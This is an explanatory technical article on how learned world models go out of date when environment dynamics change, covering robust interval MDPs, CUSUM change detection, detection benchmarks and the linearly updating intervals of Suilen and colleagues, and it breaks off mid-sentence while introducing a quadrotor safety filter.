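# World models that detect outdated dynamics and switch to cautious policies

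## How a learned model goes out of date, and what caution means

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe next, given its situation and its action. The agent, which may be a robot, a driving program or game-playing software, uses the model to compare courses of action. The term has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. The survey *World Models* (2026) also defines the term more narrowly, as a learned function that approximates how the environment's state changes in response to an action. Planning requires a model in this narrower sense, because the agent has to compare the results of actions it has not yet taken.

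The dynamics of an environment are the rules or probabilities by which actions change its state. Learning methods usually assume that dynamics are fixed. Zhu, for instance, lets them differ between environments but assumes that they stay constant over time within each one. Outside the laboratory, this assumption fails when, for example, the wind rises, a joint loses its lubricant, or a road freezes. A model is stale when the dynamics it was fitted to no longer hold. Its predictions do not show that it is stale, and it can keep making them with the same confidence as when they were right.

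Some researchers have built agents that guard against outdated models. These agents keep an explicit range of plausible dynamics rather than the usual single best estimate. They compare new observations with that range and switch to a cautious fallback policy when the two conflict. The mathematics of the range and the caution comes from the theory of robust decision-making, and much of the mathematics of the comparison comes from industrial quality control.

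### Decisions under two kinds of uncertainty

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each transition between states under each action, and a reward for each action in each state. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. For example, a delivery robot on the bank of a frozen canal can cross the ice, which succeeds with some probability and otherwise ends in a fall, or take a detour over a bridge.

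To find the best policy, an agent works out the value of each state, meaning the total reward it can expect from there on. The usual method, value iteration, starts from a guess and applies the same update, or backup, to every state until the values settle:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In each state, the best policy takes the action that attains the maximum.

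The backup requires exact transition probabilities. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) calls this "a prohibitive assumption in practice", since the probabilities may be inaccurate or estimated from a finite number of samples.

Suppose the robot's crossings succeed seven times in ten on average. Even if the robot knew this rate exactly, it could not be sure whether the next crossing would succeed. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and which no amount of data removes. A robot that has crossed only a few times is also uncertain about the rate, which might be six in ten or eight in ten. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data can reduce. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) explains that the transition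 probabilities in an MDP express aleatoric uncertainty, while uncertainty about those probabilities is epistemic.

The division has critics. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two words to mean too many things, and proposes starting from the decision at stake and the loss attached to it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some ignorance persists however much data the usual source provides, and disappears only with data from a different source. Changing dynamics create a similar problem, since no number of crossings in January can establish how the ice will behave in March. An agent needs data from the current dynamics, and if it mixes them with everything it saw before, it can grow more certain as its predictions get worse.

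### Why an ordinary learner stays stale

The simplest way to learn a transition probability is to count successes. After 10,000 attempts at an action with 9,500 successes, the estimate is 95%. If the true success rate then falls to 5% and the agent makes 100 more attempts, of which 5 succeed, the pooled estimate is still about 94% (9,505 successes in 10,100 attempts). The agent therefore still plans as though it would nearly always succeed. It would need 10,000 attempts under the new dynamics to bring the estimate down to 50%. The two rates come from a benchmark in which Suilen and colleagues swap probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 partway through learning.

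An error bar does not help if it relies on the same assumption as the estimate. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval around an observed frequency with half-width √(ln(2/α) / 2N), where N is the number of trials and α the permitted error rate. With α at 1%, the 10,000 original trials give an interval from 93.4% to 96.6%. After the 100 trials under the new dynamics, the interval runs from 92.5% to 95.7%, which is slightly narrower but still far from the true rate of 5%. The inequality assumes independent samples from one fixed distribution. Suilen and colleagues left intervals of this type out of their experiment on changing environments because the guarantee does not hold once the distribution changes.

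An agent could adapt to change by continually forgetting old data. If it counted only its latest 100 attempts, its estimate would fully reflect the new rate of 5% within 100 attempts of the change. But in a period without change, its estimate would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the full record of 10,000 attempts. Several methods therefore loosen or discard old knowledge only when there is evidence that it no longer fits. For example, the intervals of Suilen and colleagues can widen again after a prior-data conflict, which means that new observations fall outside what the current model allows for.

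Dynamics can change abruptly or gradually. An abrupt change has a change point, which separates the old data to drop from the new data to keep. Gradual change, called drift, has no such point. Last week's data are slightly wrong, last year's are more so, and each new observation differs too little from the one before to stand out.

### Planning for the worst case

A set-valued model gives a set of plausible dynamics instead of one estimate. The most common form is the interval MDP, which gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound. The set contains every assignment of probabilities that stays within the bounds and sums to 1. A robust policy maximizes the worst-case result over this set.

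Suppose the robot at the canal gets a reward of 10 for crossing successfully, −20 for falling and 0 for taking the detour, and the probability of success is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8. An agent that plans with the midpoint, 0.7, values the crossing at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 and goes across. A robust agent plans for the worst case, 0.6, values the crossing at 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 and takes the detour.

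The break-even probability is two-thirds, and the robust agent will cross only when its lower bound exceeds that. If the observed frequency stays at 0.7, Hoeffding's formula at the 1% error rate requires about 2,400 crossings to raise the lower bound to two-thirds. A robot that always takes the bridge makes none of these crossings, so it may never collect the data it needs to stop being cautious. Suilen and colleagues avoid this by exploring with an optimistic policy, which assumes the best case in the set, and computing the robust policy as the output of learning. This works where the agent can be allowed to fall while it learns.

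In a problem with many states, the worst case has to enter every backup. The survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes the calculation as a game. The agent picks an action to maximise its reward, and an imaginary opponent, by convention "nature", picks probabilities from the set to minimise it. The backup becomes a max-min:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · min over P in the set of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

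For intervals, the inner minimum takes little more than sorting. Each possible next state first receives its lower bound. Whatever probability remains forms a budget, which goes to the worst next state until that state reaches its upper bound, then to the next worst, and so on until the budget runs out. Suppose that the crossing has a third possible outcome, in which the robot turns back halfway at a cost of 2:

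| Outcome | Value | Interval | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | −20 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Turn back | −2 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Cross | 10 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.4 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 of probability to assign. Of this, 0.2 goes to the fall, raising it to its upper bound, and the other 0.2 goes to turning back. Success stays at its lower bound. The crossing is then worth −6 − 0.6 + 4 = −2.6, compared with 1 if we used the midpoints of the three intervals.

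The calculation is fast because it treats every state and action separately, but this also makes it pessimistic. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of a drone near obstacles. Wind may push the drone left or right but is unlikely to do both, yet an interval model assumes the most harmful push at every transition. A model that included such dependencies would be less pessimistic, but Suilen and colleagues report in their survey that even evaluating one policy on such a model is NP-hard in general, so no efficient general method is known.

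Treating each state-action pair separately does have one advantage when the environment changes. The survey cites a theorem by Iyengar that, if the uncertainty set imposes no dependencies between pairs, the robust value is the same whether the worst-case transition probabilities are fixed once or chosen again at every step. A robust policy therefore keeps its guarantee even if the dynamics change at every step, as long as they stay inside the set.

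The guarantee fails when the dynamics move outside the set. If the ice now holds only one time in twenty, an interval of 0.6 to 0.8 for the probability that it holds offers no protection. Making every interval wide enough to cover any conceivable change would make the robot always take detours. An agent with intervals narrow enough to be useful therefore has to detect when they no longer contain the true probabilities.

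### False alarms and detection delay

*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the statistical study of this problem to Shewhart and Page, who wanted to know when a manufacturing process had gone wrong. The distribution of a stream of observations changes at an unknown time, called the change point, and a detector has to raise an alarm soon afterwards. An alarm before the change is a false alarm, and the time between the change and the alarm is the detection delay.

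Shewhart's method examines each measurement by itself and raises an alarm when one falls outside fixed limits. Page's method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, adds up discrepancies that would be unremarkable one at a time:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

Here z_t is the standardized error at step t, which is the error minus its usual average, all divided by its usual standard deviation. Subtracting the allowance k at every step keeps ordinary errors from accumulating. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the sum from becoming negative during a long quiet period, so later errors don't have to cancel a deficit first.

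With an allowance of k = 0.5 and a threshold of h = 8, a standardized error that jumps to 2.5 and stays there adds 2 to the sum at each step. The sum runs 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and raises the alarm at the fifth step, when it first exceeds 8. A steady error of 0.4 never raises the alarm because it is below the allowance, so the sum stays at zero. A steady error of 0.6 adds 0.1 per step and raises the alarm at step 81. The allowance therefore sets how large a steady error the agent tolerates indefinitely, and the threshold sets how far the excess from larger errors must accumulate before the alarm.

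Real errors fluctuate, and then both false alarms and delays become averages. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares Page's method, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, to a rule that reacts to any single measurement more than three standard deviations out. The figures are average numbers of steps until the alarm:

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Single-measurement rule | CUSUM |
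|---|---|---|
| 0 (every alarm is false) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Accumulating errors helps detect small shifts but slightly delays the alarm for large ones. At this setting, a constant error of 0.5 would never raise an alarm because it equals the allowance. With noise, random fluctuations push the sum over the threshold after 38 steps on average.

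A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection delays longer. Lorden and Moustakides proved, as Veeravalli and Banerjee recount, that for a given average time to a false alarm, no detector has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. In an example from *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the distribution changes at step 200 and a CUSUM with a threshold of 10 raises the alarm at step 212.

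Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) extend the theory to MDPs in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*. When the old and new transition probabilities are known, the delay grows with the logarithm of the average time to a false alarm, so raising that time from a thousand steps to a million only doubles the delay. The delay is also inversely proportional to how strongly the two sets of dynamics differ, so small changes take longer to detect. In an example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, a method that is optimal for their setting still needs around 500 samples to detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation.

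For an agent, only the difference in the transitions it experiences matters, and those depend on its policy. Chen and colleagues point out that the policy that earns the most may not reveal a change soonest. In their inventory example, a shop detects a change in demand fastest by keeping its stock full at all times, presumably because an empty shelf hides how many customers wanted to buy. The robot that always takes the bridge is an extreme case, since its sensors never detect changes in the ice.

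The optimality proofs assume that observations are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known. A learning agent's trajectories satisfy neither condition. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault. Its main measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a detector scores a step after the fault higher than the corresponding step of a fault-free run, so 0.5 is chance level. Its CUSUM detector averaged 0.495. The choice of signal evidently matters as much as the method of accumulating it. Engineers can apply the CUSUM formula to rewards, as Chen and colleagues do, or to the prediction error of a neural world model.

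In the same benchmark, Mittag and colleagues compared abrupt change with drift by rescaling the lander's motion either at once or gradually over 200 steps. The best detector, which compares each outcome with the predictions of an ensemble of learned dynamics models, scored 0.927 on the abrupt version and 0.869 on the gradual one. A detector based on statistics over a moving window of recent steps took an average of 27 steps to raise an alarm after the abrupt change and 81 after the gradual one.

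The ensemble detector ranked the steps best but was almost useless as an alarm. Its average delays were 297 and 326 steps, where 334 means that the episode ended without an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out fault-free data. Most faulty steps scored higher than their fault-free counterparts but below that threshold. Any detector with a threshold set by the most extreme normal case can rank steps well and still raise the alarm too late. The order of the detectors could easily change on another task, since this was one environment with twenty episodes per fault.

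### Unfamiliar inputs and changed dynamics

An agent may meet a situation unlike anything in its training data, called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or a familiar situation that now behaves differently. For the robot, an example of the first is a canal it has never seen. An example of the second is a canal it has crossed 10,000 times, whose dynamics may have changed on the first warm day of March. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, call these cases state-based and environment-based OOD execution, and complain that earlier work lacked an agreed definition of "out of distribution" for an acting agent. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, had already treated changed dynamics as a separate detection problem.

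The confusion matters in practice because a common measure of epistemic uncertainty can help answer only one of the two questions. Engineers often train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. The predictions tend to differ where data are scarce, which marks the input as unfamiliar. On the well-known canal, all the models have learned the same 95%, and they still predict it after the thaw, when it is wrong. Only comparing the predicted outcome with the actual one can reveal the error.

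Results from Prashant and colleagues fit this account. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, a detector based on the agent's own uncertainty scored 0.877 at recognising unfamiliar states but only 0.376, worse than chance, at recognising changed physical parameters. The gap was narrower in their three other simulated environments, where the same detector scored between 0.755 and 0.850 on unfamiliar states and between 0.583 and 0.669 on changed parameters. Their own detector, which learns to reconstruct the next state given the current one, scored 0.936 on unfamiliar states and 0.860 on changed parameters in Ant.

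On the lunar lander, too, the best detector depended largely on the task. When Mittag and colleagues shifted the observed states, a density estimate, which flags states that were rare in the training data, scored 0.997. When they changed the dynamics, the ensemble of dynamics models did best. A stuck engine control changes the dynamics but also soon carries the lander into positions it never visited in training, and the density estimate did best there, with 0.919. The hardest change to detect was one in the dynamics that took effect only when the agent fired its main engine. The lander passed through mostly ordinary states, the evidence was intermittent, and the best score was 0.636.

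The two checks also work at different times. An agent can test whether an input is familiar before it acts, and so decline a crossing it does not know. It can detect changed dynamics only from the outcome of an action, so it has to see at least one unexpected outcome, and usually several, before it has grounds for caution. The exception is a change that another instrument can detect in advance. Chen and colleagues mention weather and road friction, which external sensors on a car can often detect, and a thermometer would do the same for the robot at the canal.

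## Probability intervals that react to contradicting data

When the robot at the canal starts to fall more often, it needs a rule for weighing a few bad crossings against a long good record. Suilen and colleagues use linearly updating intervals, a rule from the statistics paper *Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference* (Walter and Augustin, 2009).

The method is for MDPs small enough for the agent to list every state. The agent keeps an interval for each transition probability. A prior-data conflict here means that an outcome's frequency in a new batch of data lies outside that outcome's interval. After each update, the agent recomputes its robust policy from the current intervals, without a separate alarm or fallback policy. It becomes more cautious if the lower bounds on good outcomes have fallen.

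### Why a standard prior misses the contradiction

A Bayesian learner starts from a prior distribution, which describes what it believes about an unknown quantity, and combines it with data to get a posterior distribution. If the prior is conjugate, the posterior belongs to the same family, and updating only changes a few numbers. For a probability of success, the usual conjugate prior is the Beta distribution. It has a mean y and a strength n, where the strength is the number of imaginary trials that the prior is worth. After N real trials with k successes, the numbers become:

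new mean = (n·y + k) / (n + N), new strength = n + N

Suppose the robot starts with a prior that has a mean of 0.7 and a strength of 20, as if 14 of 20 earlier crossings had succeeded. The prior's standard deviation is 0.10. The robot then crosses ten more times. If seven crossings succeed, the mean stays at 0.7 and the standard deviation falls to 0.082. If only two succeed, the mean falls to 0.53 and the standard deviation to 0.090.

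If the true rate were 0.7, two or fewer successes in ten would occur about once in 630 batches. The robot has seen strong evidence that something is wrong, yet it becomes more certain of its estimate, because the strength rises by ten whatever the outcomes are. That estimate, 0.53, matches neither the old record nor the new crossings. *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (2016), which applies these ideas to the failure of technical components, calls the result "a false sense of certainty".

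Replacing the single mean with a range does not solve the problem. If the prior means run from 0.6 to 0.8 and the strength is still 20, seven successes give an interval from 0.63 to 0.77, and two successes give one from 0.47 to 0.60. Both are 0.13 wide. Walter and Augustin showed that in a class of models designed to express ignorance, the width of the posterior interval depends on the number of observations but not on their values.

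### A range of prior strengths

Their remedy extends an idea that Peter Walley had published in 1991 for the case of two outcomes. The learner keeps a range of strengths as well as a range of means. Every combination of a mean and a strength is one prior, the learner updates all of them, and the new interval runs from the lowest posterior mean to the highest. Walter (2013), in *Generalized Bayesian Inference under Prior-Data Conflict*, a thesis that reprints the 2009 paper, derives the two ends:

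new p_low = (n·p_low + k) / (n + N), where n = n_high if k/N ≥ p_low, and n = n_low otherwise

new p_high = (n·p_high + k) / (n + N), where n = n_high if k/N ≤ p_high, and n = n_low otherwise

Both strengths then grow by N. A weak prior moves much further towards the data than a strong one, so when the data fall below the interval, the weakest prior gives the lowest posterior mean and the strongest gives the highest. The interval stretches between these two means.

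For example, an interval might run from 0.6 to 0.8, with strengths from 2 to 20, before ten trials. If seven trials succeed, the frequency of 0.7 lies inside the interval, so both bounds use the strength of 20. The lower bound becomes (12 + 7)/30 = 0.63 and the upper bound (16 + 7)/30 = 0.77. If only two succeed, the frequency of 0.2 falls below the lower bound, so that bound uses the strength of 2 and becomes (1.2 + 2)/12 = 0.27. The upper bound still uses 20 and becomes (16 + 2)/30 = 0.60. The interval's width therefore shrinks from 0.2 to 0.13 when the data agree with it and grows to 0.33 when they conflict.

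There is a formula for the new width, where w is the old width and Δ is the distance from the observed frequency to the nearer end of the interval:

new width = n_high·w / (n_high + N) + Δ·N·(n_high − n_low) / ((n_high + N)·(n_low + N))

A fixed prior strength would give only the first term. The second term is zero when the data agree with the priors and grows in proportion to the conflict. In the example, the two terms are 0.13 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. For a given Δ, the second term is largest when N equals the square root of n_low·n_high, which is about six trials here. With more data, the new evidence outweighs every prior in the set, and the interval narrows again around the new rate. A batch of 100 crossings with 20 successes would give an interval from 0.21 to 0.30.

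Walter notes that the model may cope poorly with very slight or very extreme conflicts, and quotes a referee's more basic objection that Bayesian methods cannot allow for surprise and generalised versions may only hide this better. The objection has some force here because the learner never discards a prior that the data have refuted. It only lets the weaker priors in the set pull one end of the interval towards the data. *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (2016) later refined the model by changing the shape of the set so that the interval also becomes especially narrow when prior and data agree especially well.

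### Two versions of the rule

In the original rule, Walter and Augustin choose the strength separately for each bound of each outcome. In the version that Suilen and colleagues print for MDPs, all the lower bounds of an action switch to the weak strength if any one outcome falls below its lower bound, and all the upper bounds switch if any one outcome exceeds its upper bound.

With two outcomes, a surprisingly low frequency of success is also a surprisingly high frequency of failure, so every bound switches. After two successes in ten, the upper bound for success becomes (1.6 + 2)/12 = 0.30 instead of 0.60. The resulting interval, 0.27 to 0.30, is much narrower than the interval after agreement.

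An example in Walter's thesis confirms that the original method treats each outcome separately. The example has three categories, strengths from 1 to 25, and five observations that conflict with the prior ranges of two categories but not with the middle category's range of 0.2 to 0.8. The middle category ends with a range of 0.2 to 0.7, whereas the printed MDP rule would give 0.2 to 0.3. The difference may be a misprint, but *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026), which adapts the method to systems whose state is hidden from the observer, also describes a single switch for all the transitions from a state.

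If the shared switch gives every upper bound the same strength n, the amount by which the upper bounds sum to more than 1 is multiplied by n/(n + N) at each update, because the counts of all outcomes add up to N. The amount by which the lower bounds sum to less than 1 shrinks in the same way. The total width of an action's intervals therefore falls at every update, even after a conflict. A single interval can still widen if the action has three or more outcomes, but none widens with two outcomes and the starting intervals that Suilen and colleagues use.

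The paper's appendix contains a proof that valid probabilities always remain within the bounds. The claim is true under the printed rule, but one step of the proof reverses an inequality and wrongly concludes that the sum of the upper bounds increases after a conflict. In the ten-trial example, the sum falls from 1.2 to 1.03.

The printed rule makes the robot less cautious than the original rule does after surprisingly good results, but not after surprisingly bad ones. After two successes in ten attempts, both rules give a lower bound of 0.27 on the probability of success, so a robust policy treats the crossing as equally dangerous under either. After ten successes in ten, the original rule gives 0.73 and the printed rule gives 0.93. If a fall has a reward of −60 and a successful crossing has a reward of 10, crossing is worthwhile only when the probability of success is above 0.86, so the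 robot would cross under the printed rule but stay on the bank under the original. Yet a robot with a true success rate of 0.75 succeeds ten times in a row about 6% of the time, so the printed rule raises the lower bound far too quickly after good results.

### Noise and the size of a batch

Neither version allows for sampling error when it tests for a conflict. If the true rate is 0.7, in the middle of the interval from 0.6 to 0.8, ten trials produce a frequency outside the interval about 30% of the time. Walter considers requiring a minimum discrepancy before declaring a conflict, but prefers to set the minimum at zero. CUSUM, by contrast, has an allowance that absorbs ordinary errors.

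The batch size therefore matters a great deal. A single trial has a frequency of 0 or 1, so if the interval excludes both, an agent that updates after every trial finds a conflict every time. The table shows how ten trials change an initial interval of 0.6 to 0.8 with strengths from 2 to 20. In the second row, the third, sixth and ninth trials fail.

| Ten trials | Outcome by outcome | Shared switch |
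|---|---|---|
| 7 successes, one batch | 0.63 to 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| 7 successes, one at a time | 0.49 to 0.87 | 0.68 to 0.72 |
| 2 successes, one batch | 0.27 to 0.60 | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| 10 successes, one batch | 0.73 to 0.97 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

If the agent processes the same seven successes one at a time instead of in a single batch, the interval is almost three times as wide under the original rule and less than a third as wide under the shared switch. Suilen and colleagues note that the intervals converge to the true probabilities whatever the batch size, provided the environment does not change. This convergence assumes unlimited data, but an agent facing a changed environment has little data.

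In the experiments, a batch ends when the count for some action or transition has doubled since the last update. Batches therefore grow as learning proceeds, which makes the frequencies less noisy but the updates rarer. An agent that has tried an action 10,000 times may try it another 10,000 times before it revises its model, unless some other count doubles sooner. If the dynamics change in the middle of a batch, the update mixes old outcomes with new ones.

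*Dynamic Regret in Time-varying MDPs with Intermittent Information* (2026) analyzes such gaps theoretically. It divides an agent's loss in a changing environment into errors made when the agent updates and plans, and loss that accumulates between updates, while the agent acts on stale information. The second part depends on how long the gaps are and how fast the environment changes. A doubling schedule lengthens the gaps as the agent gains experience, so the same drift would cause greater loss for an experienced agent than for a new one.

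### The cap on prior strength

Strengths grow with every trial, so the interval eventually stops reacting to conflicting data. After 10,000 attempts at an action, strengths of 2 and 20 have become 10,002 and 10,020. Suppose the interval has narrowed to about 0.95 and the true success rate then falls to 5%. After 100 more attempts with 5 successes, both bounds equal 0.941 to three decimal places. The ordinary learner's pooled estimate gives the same result, because the weak and strong priors now hardly differ.

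For changing environments, Suilen and colleagues therefore cap both strengths. With a cap of 10 on the lower strength and 20 on the upper, past data never counts for more than 20 trials. The same 100 attempts now give a lower bound of (9.5 + 5)/110 = 0.13 and, under the original rule, an upper bound of (19 + 5)/120 = 0.20. After another 100 attempts with 5 successes, the interval runs from 0.057 to 0.075. After long training, the speed of adaptation depends almost entirely on the cap, which moves the result from 0.94 to either 0.13 or 0.20, depending on which strength is used.

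A low cap also makes the agent forget earlier data when nothing has changed. Suppose the true rate stays at 95% and a batch of 100 happens to contain 93 successes, which is within one standard error of the expected number. Under the original rule, the capped interval moves from 0.95 to between 0.932 and 0.933. It no longer contains the true rate, and it is only about a tenth of a percentage point wide. With 100 trials alone, Hoeffding's formula at the 1% error rate would allow 16 points either way. A robust policy computed from the capped interval is therefore barely more cautious than one computed from a single estimate. A low cap lets the model follow a change quickly, but the resulting interval understates the agent's uncertainty.

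A chapter of the doctoral thesis *Robust and Reliable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Suilen, 2025) describes combining the intervals with a sliding window that discards old data. The window serves the same purpose as the cap and has a similar drawback when the environment is stable.

### Experiments with a reversed chain

Suilen and colleagues compared their intervals with three other ways of learning an MDP:

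- PAC intervals, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", are intervals from Hoeffding's inequality.
- MAP estimation, short for "maximum a posteriori", gives the single most probable value under a conjugate prior.
- UCRL2 is a reinforcement learning algorithm that puts very wide intervals around its estimates and normally acts on the best case within them. For a fair comparison, they changed it to output a robust policy.

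The six small test problems included a 10-by-10 grid with traps, a simplified aircraft encounter, a choice among 99 gambles and a betting game with 300 states. Linearly updating intervals started between 0.0001 and 0.9999, with strengths of 5 and 10. The researchers ran each experiment 100 times.

In unchanging environments, the linearly updating intervals were the first to yield an optimal policy on every problem, although PAC intervals did about equally well on two of them. MAP estimation often overestimated how well its policy would perform. The three interval methods generally underestimated their policies' performance, as cautious methods should.

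UCRL2 was the slowest because its formula produces very wide intervals. In a problem with 30 states and 3 actions, its interval after 10,000 trials of an action still extends about 0.87 on either side of the estimate at step 100,000, which rules out almost nothing. Hoeffding's formula gives 0.016 for the same number of trials.

The adaptation test uses a chain of 30 states in which the agent tries to reach the far end in as few steps as possible. One action moves it forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise sends it back to the start. A second action has these probabilities reversed, and a third moves it forward half the time. After 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 trajectories, the first two actions swap probabilities, so the best action becomes the worst.

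Acting on an outdated model makes reaching the end of the chain take far longer. An agent that always picks the best action needs about 69 steps on average. If it keeps to the same action after the swap, it needs about 6 × 10³⁷. The action with even odds would still take about a billion steps.

Of the three methods tested on the swap, only linearly updating intervals reached an optimal policy both before and after it, and lower caps made the recovery faster. MAP estimation and UCRL2 had similar caps on their priors and still failed, so a cap alone does not explain the result. Exploration probably mattered too, because optimism leads an agent with intervals to try actions it is unsure of, while a single estimate has no range from which to pick a best case.

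The researchers found that the agent also needed some randomness, especially on the chain. It chose the optimistic action only 80% of the time and otherwise picked one of the others at random. Before the swap, the agent learns that one action nearly always sends it back to the start. That action's upper bound is then so low that optimism alone would not lead the agent to try it again, even after the swap makes it the best action available. The intervals change only when new data arrive, so the interval for an action the agent has stopped trying does not widen as time passes.

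The experiment shows that the method can recover from a complete reversal, but does not test whether the agent is safe while it recovers. It measures the value of the robust policy after each update and does not count failures during exploration, which on the chain only send the agent back to the start. The tests of change, on the chain and the betting game, each involve a single abrupt swap. Under gradual drift, small conflicts may keep shifting the intervals toward the true rates without the intervals ever catching up.

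### What the model must know in advance

The method assumes that the agent knows the transition graph, which specifies which states each action can lead to. Every possible transition has a probability interval with a lower bound above zero, and every impossible one has a probability of zero. If an action can lead to only one state, that transition has a fixed probability of one. The graph stays fixed as the agent updates the intervals.

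Because the model only updates the probabilities of transitions already in its graph, it cannot represent many of the changes that matter most. If a barge breaks a channel through the ice, the robot may end up in the water, but the model has no interval to update if its graph lacks that state. If turning on the spot has always worked, the model gives it a probability of one and cannot represent a wheel that has started to slip. A transition that disappears is less of a problem, because its interval can approach zero. The experiments on changing environments keep the graph fixed and change only the probabilities.

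Linearly updating intervals continue to work after the dynamics change, but they have no stated probability of containing the true value, even before the change. PAC intervals do have this statistical guarantee, but only while the dynamics stay fixed. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) acknowledges that linearly updating intervals lack a guarantee, but reports that they are tighter than guaranteed ones and that their results held up in practice.

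That paper also uses a simplified version with one strength instead of a range, which removes the reaction to conflict. In its experiments the initial strength is zero. Its formula then makes both bounds equal to the observed frequency after the first batch, so the interval shrinks to a point. A system described as using "linearly updating intervals" therefore won't necessarily become more cautious when data contradict it.

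### The cost of learning every transition separately

Each state-action pair needs its own data, because what the agent learns about one pair doesn't carry over to another. Collecting 1,000 samples for each of a million pairs takes a billion samples. Even then, by Hoeffding's formula at the 1% error rate, each interval would extend about 5 percentage points on either side of the estimate, and 10,000 of the million intervals could miss the true value.

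A guarantee for the whole model requires even more samples. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) explains that the learner has to divide the permitted error among all the probabilities it estimates. If a million probabilities share a total error of 1%, intervals of the same width need 3.6 times as many samples, or 3.6 billion. Suilen and colleagues reduce the number of samples by sampling only along paths towards the goal. But state-action pairs away from those paths keep their old intervals, and the agent may need those pairs to find a new route after a change.

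Schnitzer and colleagues address this by describing a state by several components and learning how each component changes. In one of their test problems, a computer network, a machine is more likely to fail if its neighbours have failed. Ten machines, each either working or failed, have 1,024 joint states. If each machine depends only on itself and two neighbours, there are eight combinations of working and failed machines to consider for each one, and so 80 failure probabilities to learn for each action. Every step also provides an observation of all ten machines.

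Planning for the worst case is difficult once the components are recombined. The probability that two independent events both happen is the product p·q, but multiplying the interval bounds separately for each outcome allows combinations of probabilities that no p and q can produce. Suppose p lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and q between 0.1 and 0.3. A joint probability of 0.18 requires p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, so the probability that only the first event happens must be 0.42. The multiplied bounds would also allow that probability to be 0.14 while the joint probability is 0.18. A robust policy that plans for such impossible cases is more pessimistic than it needs to be.

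Schnitzer and colleagues exclude most of these cases with McCormick envelopes, a set of linear inequalities that enclose the product tightly. On an aircraft problem with 11,153 states, an exact calculation guaranteed a value of 0.73 in 2,536 seconds. Multiplying the bounds took 6 seconds but guaranteed only 0.65. The envelopes guaranteed 0.73 in 44 seconds.

The factored learner with envelopes also needed far less data on the aircraft problem. It took 60,000 trajectories to reach a guarantee at 99.99% confidence, while a learner that treated every state separately needed a million to reach the same guarantee. This reduction depends on someone knowing which components affect which.

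These guarantees hold for a fixed environment. Schnitzer and colleagues build their intervals from all the data so far, without capping the amount of data or testing whether new data conflict with old, so the intervals would become outdated just as a pooled estimate does. A factored model should still suit changing environments well, because if a machine started to fail more often, data from hundreds of joint states would contradict the same few intervals. A learner that treats every state separately would have to detect the change again in each of them.

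## A quadrotor that backs away from an unexpected wind

The methods for small MDPs keep a separate interval for every transition. A flying robot can't do this because its height and speed vary continuously, so it almost never returns to exactly the same state. It has to apply what it learns at one height to nearby heights. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) built a system that does this for a quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors, and tested it by switching on a fan that the vehicle had never encountered.

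Their world model is a short physical equation with a learned correction. In vertical flight, the state x consists of the height and the vertical speed, and the equation is

acceleration = k·u + c + d(x)

where u is the thrust command, between 0 and 1, k and c are constants (c includes gravity), and d(x) is the effect of all the forces that the equation leaves out at state x, expressed as an acceleration. The system estimates d(x), puts an interval around the estimate and works out where the vehicle can stay safe against any force in the interval. A safety filter, meaning a supervisor that overrides the task controller only when safety is in doubt, then uses the result in flight.

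### Estimating the force at each state

The system measures the force by subtracting the acceleration the equation predicts from the observed acceleration. If the thrust should produce 1.0 m/s² upwards and the vehicle accelerates at only 0.4 m/s², the measurement is −0.6 m/s².

A Gaussian process extends such measurements to other states by assuming that the force varies smoothly. It treats the forces at any group of states as jointly normally distributed, and a formula called the kernel sets how strongly the forces at two states are correlated. With one state variable, the kernel that Fisac and colleagues use is

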